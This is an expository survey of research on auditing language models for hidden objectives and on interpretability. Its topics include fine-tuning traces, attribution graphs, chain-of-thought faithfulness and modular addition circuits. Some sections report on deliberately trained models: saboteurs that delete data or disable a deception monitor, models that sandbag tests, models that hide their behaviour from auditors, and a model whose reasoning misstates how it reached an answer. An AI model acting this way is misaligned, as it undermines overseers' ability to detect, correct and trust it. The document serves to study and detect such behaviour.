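A chat model works on a single text in which markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. An auditor can insert the marker that opens a user's message and let the model continue, so that it writes what a user might say.

This was useful for auditing models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Plain conversation rarely exposed this behaviour, because the agent had no particular reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the models wrote user messages, they produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". The agent then compared how a model treated users from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

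The model had reproduced the kind of user that appeared in its training data. This is a little surprising for the model trained on example conversations, because the training that instilled the behaviour corrected only the assistant's replies. The method recovers something like a sample of the training data rather than the objective itself, so the auditor still has to work out why those users matter.

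Further training can make this method fail. In Marks and colleagues' original model, about 1.2% of such user messages revealed something about reward models' flaws. In Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues' version, the rate fell to almost zero after training against confessions, even though that training hadn't used this method.

### Why the training method matters

The difficulty of auditing a behaviour depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had instilled it. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found it. Training on the documents teaches a model to describe the behaviour, so it can more easily repeat the description. Before any training in concealment, models trained on the documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on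 conversations.

The documents also help explain why continuing plain text was the best tool overall, since it is close to what these models did in training. In one group of the models, audits that used it succeeded 86.6% of the time.

How the models learned concealment also affected how often audits succeeded. Some models learned only from examples of successful concealment, while others also learned from confessions labelled as bad. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had seen only successful concealment were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all the tools. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had also trained on the confessions. For these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents a future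 model with a hidden objective, so neither average reliably predicts how often audits of such a model would succeed.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated

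δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

for each of the first five tokens, using a layer in the middle of the network. Averaging cancels differences that vary from text to text and leaves whatever is constant, just as averaging the residuals of many photographs leaves a camera's sensor pattern.

The researchers then translated δ into words, or added it to the model's activations during text generation to strengthen the effect of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words such as "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with baking. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from lists of numbers, δ translated into "cat" and "kitty".

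Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that had access to δ and could ask at most five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat, with up to 50 questions, did so for 39%. Both agents had more trouble with details: the agent with δ gave a reasonably specific description for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

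The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favoring cakes in every context. In a follow-up test, removing δ made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected if the trace came from overfitting.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agent on average could no longer identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Some models also learned the intended facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that artificial test models may be much easier to interpret than real ones.

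A more sensitive method can still detect signs of fine-tuning when the fine-tuning text is mixed with unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores a model gives every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a text, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared most often in these lists across many texts. This found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

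They also tried it on Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues' version of the auditing-game model. Without any training data, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 flaws. "AI" topped the list, with "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin" close behind.

This result is less impressive than finding a third of the flaws would be. The word "Kotlin" doesn't reveal which feature of Kotlin code reward models supposedly dislike, and the researchers could see the full list of flaws when they matched words to them. With 52 flaws on that list, a word as general as "math" could easily match one by luck. Still, an auditor could use the list of words to decide which subjects to ask about, and would need only the original model and both models' scores to produce it.

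### Teaching a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They created 4,760 sets of weight changes, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, but only after it was given a secret code. They trained on 4,660 of these and tested on the other 100.

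The method named the topics well, with answers averaging 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for one version of Qwen3. Asking the fine-tuned model what topic it had trained on averaged 1.21. But a version of the method trained to name the codes instead found none in 100 tests on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working back from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than discovering the behaviour.

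The method also failed on unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning. Extra weights trained to name hidden topics averaged only 1.25 at summarizing the news stories a model had learned. In effect, they worked only for a closed-set question about the type of change they had been trained on. Identifying a model's unknown objective is an open-set question, and adding more training examples might or might not cover it.

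### How realistic are the test models?

Minder and colleagues' warning suggests that research on test models makes auditing look too easy. Poor training can also make auditing look too hard, because it can damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that make decisions by a hidden rule. Their conversation quality was about 86% of the original model's. Retraining them on the same rules by a different method restored much of the lost ability.

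The researchers then tested the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from an earlier layer. Its success at finding the hidden rules tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

They saw a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which uses different training methods to instil the same few harmless behaviours. The logit lens worked better on models that did well on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations, and 19 models isn't many, but they suggest that a tool's success on test models can understate as well as overstate what it would find in a real one.

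### Audits of sabotaging models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They audited five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of them benign. They had trained the other three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but hadn't trained them to hide it from auditors.

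An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Flipping a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32.

Some of the evidence was blatant. When a user asked one saboteur to fix a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for deception and other dangerous behaviour, the model changed the program so that it no longer checked for such behaviour. Another saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, though such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

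The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations because even the benign versions misbehaved more often than the released model. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

Concealment makes the task much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these from the benign models and, according to Kocher and colleagues, classified only one of the five correctly. Further training on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement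 doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

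## Working out how a model reached an answer

Even when a model is honest and its answer is correct, it can be hard to find out how the model reached that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found that it had instead used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit.

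The rough path contained a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. The precise path contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Neither path determines the sum alone, but if the rough path narrows it to between 88 and 97, say, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

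We can't tell from the answer which account is right, because both methods give 95. Mistakes might be more informative, since forgetting to carry gives 85, while a poor estimate of the size could give either 85 or 105.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum again in the conversation where the model gave its explanation, and found the same features. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights, a process that doesn't ensure the explanation matches the method.

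### Tracing the two paths

The researchers couldn't read the paths directly from the model's activations, so they trained a *replacement model* that imitates part of the original using 30 million features. These resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder but also reproduce the calculations that lead from one layer to the next. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in detail.

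For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement model's activity differs from the original's. They also copy the original's *attention patterns*, which determine how much information moves from one word to another, and hold them fixed. This makes it fairly simple to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 contributes 6 to the next feature if the connection between them has a weight of 3. These contributions form a network from the prompt to the answer, called an *attribution graph*. The researchers remove its weaker parts and group similar features by hand.

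The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing that model's activity. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in many texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit.

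This is much better evidence than the model's own explanation, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making it. But the method leaves a lot out. It copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so in a test with antonyms the graph couldn't show an important step that took place there. By design, it also leaves the corrections unexplained.

Some of the tests are not fully independent of the graph. When the researchers change a feature, their technique holds the activity in earlier layers at chosen values, so effects within those layers are guaranteed to match some of the graph's predictions. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. But to change an answer, they often had to push features far beyond their normal strength, up to six times normal strength in one experiment, which suggests that the graph was missing other routes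 to the same answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly published the successes. The addition example is therefore good evidence that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Is written reasoning a record?

The model explained its sum only after answering. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a *chain of thought*. This could be more reliable because each new word depends on the words already written, so the text is part of the process as well as the product. But the question can also influence the answer directly, through the network's internal activity, without that influence appearing in the text.

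Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if its steps correspond to the reasoning that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested this in Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. The results varied by model and task, so faithfulness isn't a fixed property of a model.

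Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured that option, and others were hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

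At Claude's rate, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is very weak evidence that the model ignored it. A model that used the hint would not mention it 75% of the time, and one that didn't use it would almost never mention it, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.75. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had used the hint should lower that only to 43% after reading such a chain. A chain that attributes the answer to the hint is much stronger evidence that the model used it.

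Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, so a reader who didn't check the cosine would have no reason to doubt them.

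These tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, published by the AI evaluator METR, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps of calculation to decode. When the models couldn't decode a hint without writing, those that used it almost always wrote out the decoding. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because the hints in those questions were still easy to use.

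A long calculation that the model couldn't do without writing it out is probably a real part of how it reached the answer. Its stated motives deserve more suspicion. But as models improve, they will likely need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku could already do some two-step reasoning internally.

Models trained to reason at length seem to be more faithful than others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planting hints, by asking pairs of yes-or-no questions that should get opposite answers. If a model gives the same answer to both, with a different argument for each, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalization. Reasoning models did better overall but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* describes a test of three reasoning models that also found them substantially more faithful than their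 ordinary counterparts, though that test used only one kind of hint.

Work from 2026 separates questions that earlier studies tended to combine. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is roughly how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. A chain of thought can contain nothing false and still be hard to monitor because it omits an important factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines a gap between the reasoning and the answer in models with public weights. Readers often see only the final answer, which may omit something acknowledged in the reasoning.

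### Adding on a clock face

A small network offers a better chance of finding the whole method. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks trained on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It relies on formulas such as

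cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

so the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

Some networks instead used what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm, which needs only the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards 7. The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2, and their halfway point lies towards 1, which is opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line from 7 to 1. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line the point is on, as if the circle were a pizza cut through the centre.

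The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on every line. In an idealized network with numbers from 0 to p − 1, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(π(a − b)/p)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

On the 12-hour clock, the Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 8 + 6 and 10 + 4. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock. The networks in the study did not have this problem because they used an odd number of positions, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, and combined several circles with the numbers in different orders.

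An observer can't tell an accurate Clock network from an accurate Pizza network by their answers alone, but can if the scores are also available, because only the Pizza scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. How much an observer can infer therefore depends partly on how much of the output they can see. Similarly, a polarized light microscope can distinguish cotton from rayon when a spectrometer can't.

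Which algorithm a network used depended on its design. As Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and how much it used attention, the algorithm switched sharply from one to the other. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, so naming a single algorithm can oversimplify how a network reached its answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the difference is less fundamental than it seems. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and the network combines sets with different spacings. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when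 divided by 5. This could reasonably serve as a single explanation of how both kinds of network add, but an engineer who wanted to modify a network would need to know which version it used.

Full language models may also add in different ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. This account may still overlap with Claude's two paths, because position along a helix can represent a number's rough size, and if each turn covers ten numbers, position around it gives the last digit.

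### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can at least tell Clock and Pizza networks apart by looking inside them. Méloux and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked whether a single network has only one correct explanation when every weight is known. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as *exclusive or*, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

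Researchers found that a network's behaviour could be explained in more than one way. Different parts of the network, called *circuits*, could each reproduce its behaviour alone. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal activity.

It is easy to build an example of the second problem by hand. Let a network have two hidden units, where a and b are the inputs and negative values become 0:

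- first unit = a + b
- second unit = a + b − 1
- output = first unit − 2 × second unit

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is logical. The first unit detects whether either input is 1, the second detects whether both are, and the output shows whether exactly one is. Another explanation is arithmetical. The first unit counts the ones, the second detects a carry, and the output is the last binary digit of their sum.

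An intervention may not show which explanation is correct. Suppose a researcher copies the first unit's value of 2 from the last row into the second row. The output becomes 2. If any output above one half counts as a 1, both explanations predict the result of this and every other combination of values in the table. The exact outputs slightly favour the arithmetical account, since only it explains why the output is 2 and not 1.

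How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it, even if it isn't unique. A claim about what the network "really" computes would need stricter criteria. The results also come from tiny networks. A larger network has far more internal activity for an explanation to match, which should rule out many candidates, but it also has far more candidates, too many to check.

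### Do researchers need the training history?

Even a correct description of a mechanism may not explain why the network has it. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra makes this argument in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The title refers to studying a finished model as if it had no evolutionary past. She compares this with the case of cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. People long saw the bird that raised the chick as a generous host, and could recognize it as the victim of a trick only by considering how the behaviour evolved. Without an evolutionary history, Saphra writes, it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

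She wants researchers to examine checkpoints from training as well as the final network. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". *How a model got its weights* makes a similar case and says that much of its author's own research had looked only at final checkpoints.

Checkpoints saved during training can reveal how a network developed its method, as they did for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues followed a network through training and found three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The network first memorized its training examples, then gradually built the Clock algorithm, and finally discarded what it had memorized. Judged only by its accuracy on new sums, it would have seemed to discover the method suddenly, at about the time of the cleanup.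 Someone with only the finished network would find the Clock algorithm but might never suspect that the network had once relied on memory.

The best reply is that many questions can be answered without this history. *Interpretability Creationism* concedes that people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution, and that researchers can show from a finished model which properties its neurons respond to. Similarly, the test with the *Polymer* citation shows what one feature does in the current model, and knowing how the feature developed wouldn't change the result. A feature that appears just before an ability isn't necessarily its cause, and Saphra accepts that conclusions drawn from training may themselves need experiments to confirm them.

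Her argument is therefore strongest for claims about purpose or origin, such as whether a unit is still useful or left over from an earlier stage of training. But developers rarely publish their checkpoints, so outsiders usually can't follow her advice for the models that matter most to them.

### Worked out or recalled?

A model can also give a correct answer because the answer was in its training data. Membership inference can at best show that a text was in that data, not that the model relied on it for a particular answer.

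One approach is to examine the model's internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce that change. But they also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time, so the model was both reasoning and recalling. It similarly relied on recall when adding 36 and 59, using a memorized table of one-digit sums.

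Someone without access to a model's internal activity can test how it reached an answer by altering the problem. Changing a puzzle's numbers should make a model fail if it has memorized the answer, perhaps by giving the old one, but a model that can work the answer out should usually still succeed. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also changed the rules, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 36 + 58 is 105. The models of the time did much worse on these than on ordinary sums but still got some right, which suggests a mixture of general skill and familiarity with base 10.

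Accuracy may drop because the altered problems are harder, and not because the model recalled answers to the originals. A fairer test is to make the same kind of change to problems written after the model's training. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on old problems but only from 80% to 75% on new ones. The change itself then seems to account for about 5 percentage points of the drop on old problems, and familiarity probably accounts for the other 15. This estimate applies to the whole set of problems and doesn't identify which answers the model recalled.

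### A disputed discovery

It is much harder to tell whether a model worked something out when the answer is a unique discovery. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a known type of enzyme with a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles part of the gene-editing system CRISPR. Its function is unknown.

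According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 AI agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already been studying these enzymes for four years. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times he worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

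Mestre told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as his. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied his work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that people had contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

The similarity is weak evidence of how Claude reached the result. The repeats are in the viruses' DNA, so two groups that examined the same enzymes should describe a similar pattern even if neither knew of the other's work. A shared detail that isn't in the DNA would be much stronger evidence. For example, Mestre's team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". If the agents had used that name without finding it in a published source, it would have strongly suggested a leak.

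Besides discovering the answer independently or learning it from training on Mestre's drafts, Claude could have learned part of it from published work and found the rest in the data. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". People may also have guided Claude. Anthropic says its scientists only wrote the initial prompt and did the laboratory work, but according to its technical report, they also directed a later stage of the analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

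The full prompt and the agents' logs would help show how much people had guided the search, but they would be less useful for ruling out recall from training. One agent wrote that the DNA beside the gene was "spectacular" and that it could see the repeats "by eye". A model that had learned about the pattern in training might have written the same thing as one that had just discovered it.

Researchers could also alter the problem by planting an invented enzyme system with its own unusual repeats in a copy of the database, then running the agents again with the same prompt. If the agents found it, independent discovery of the real system would be more plausible, though this wouldn't show that the first search had worked that way.
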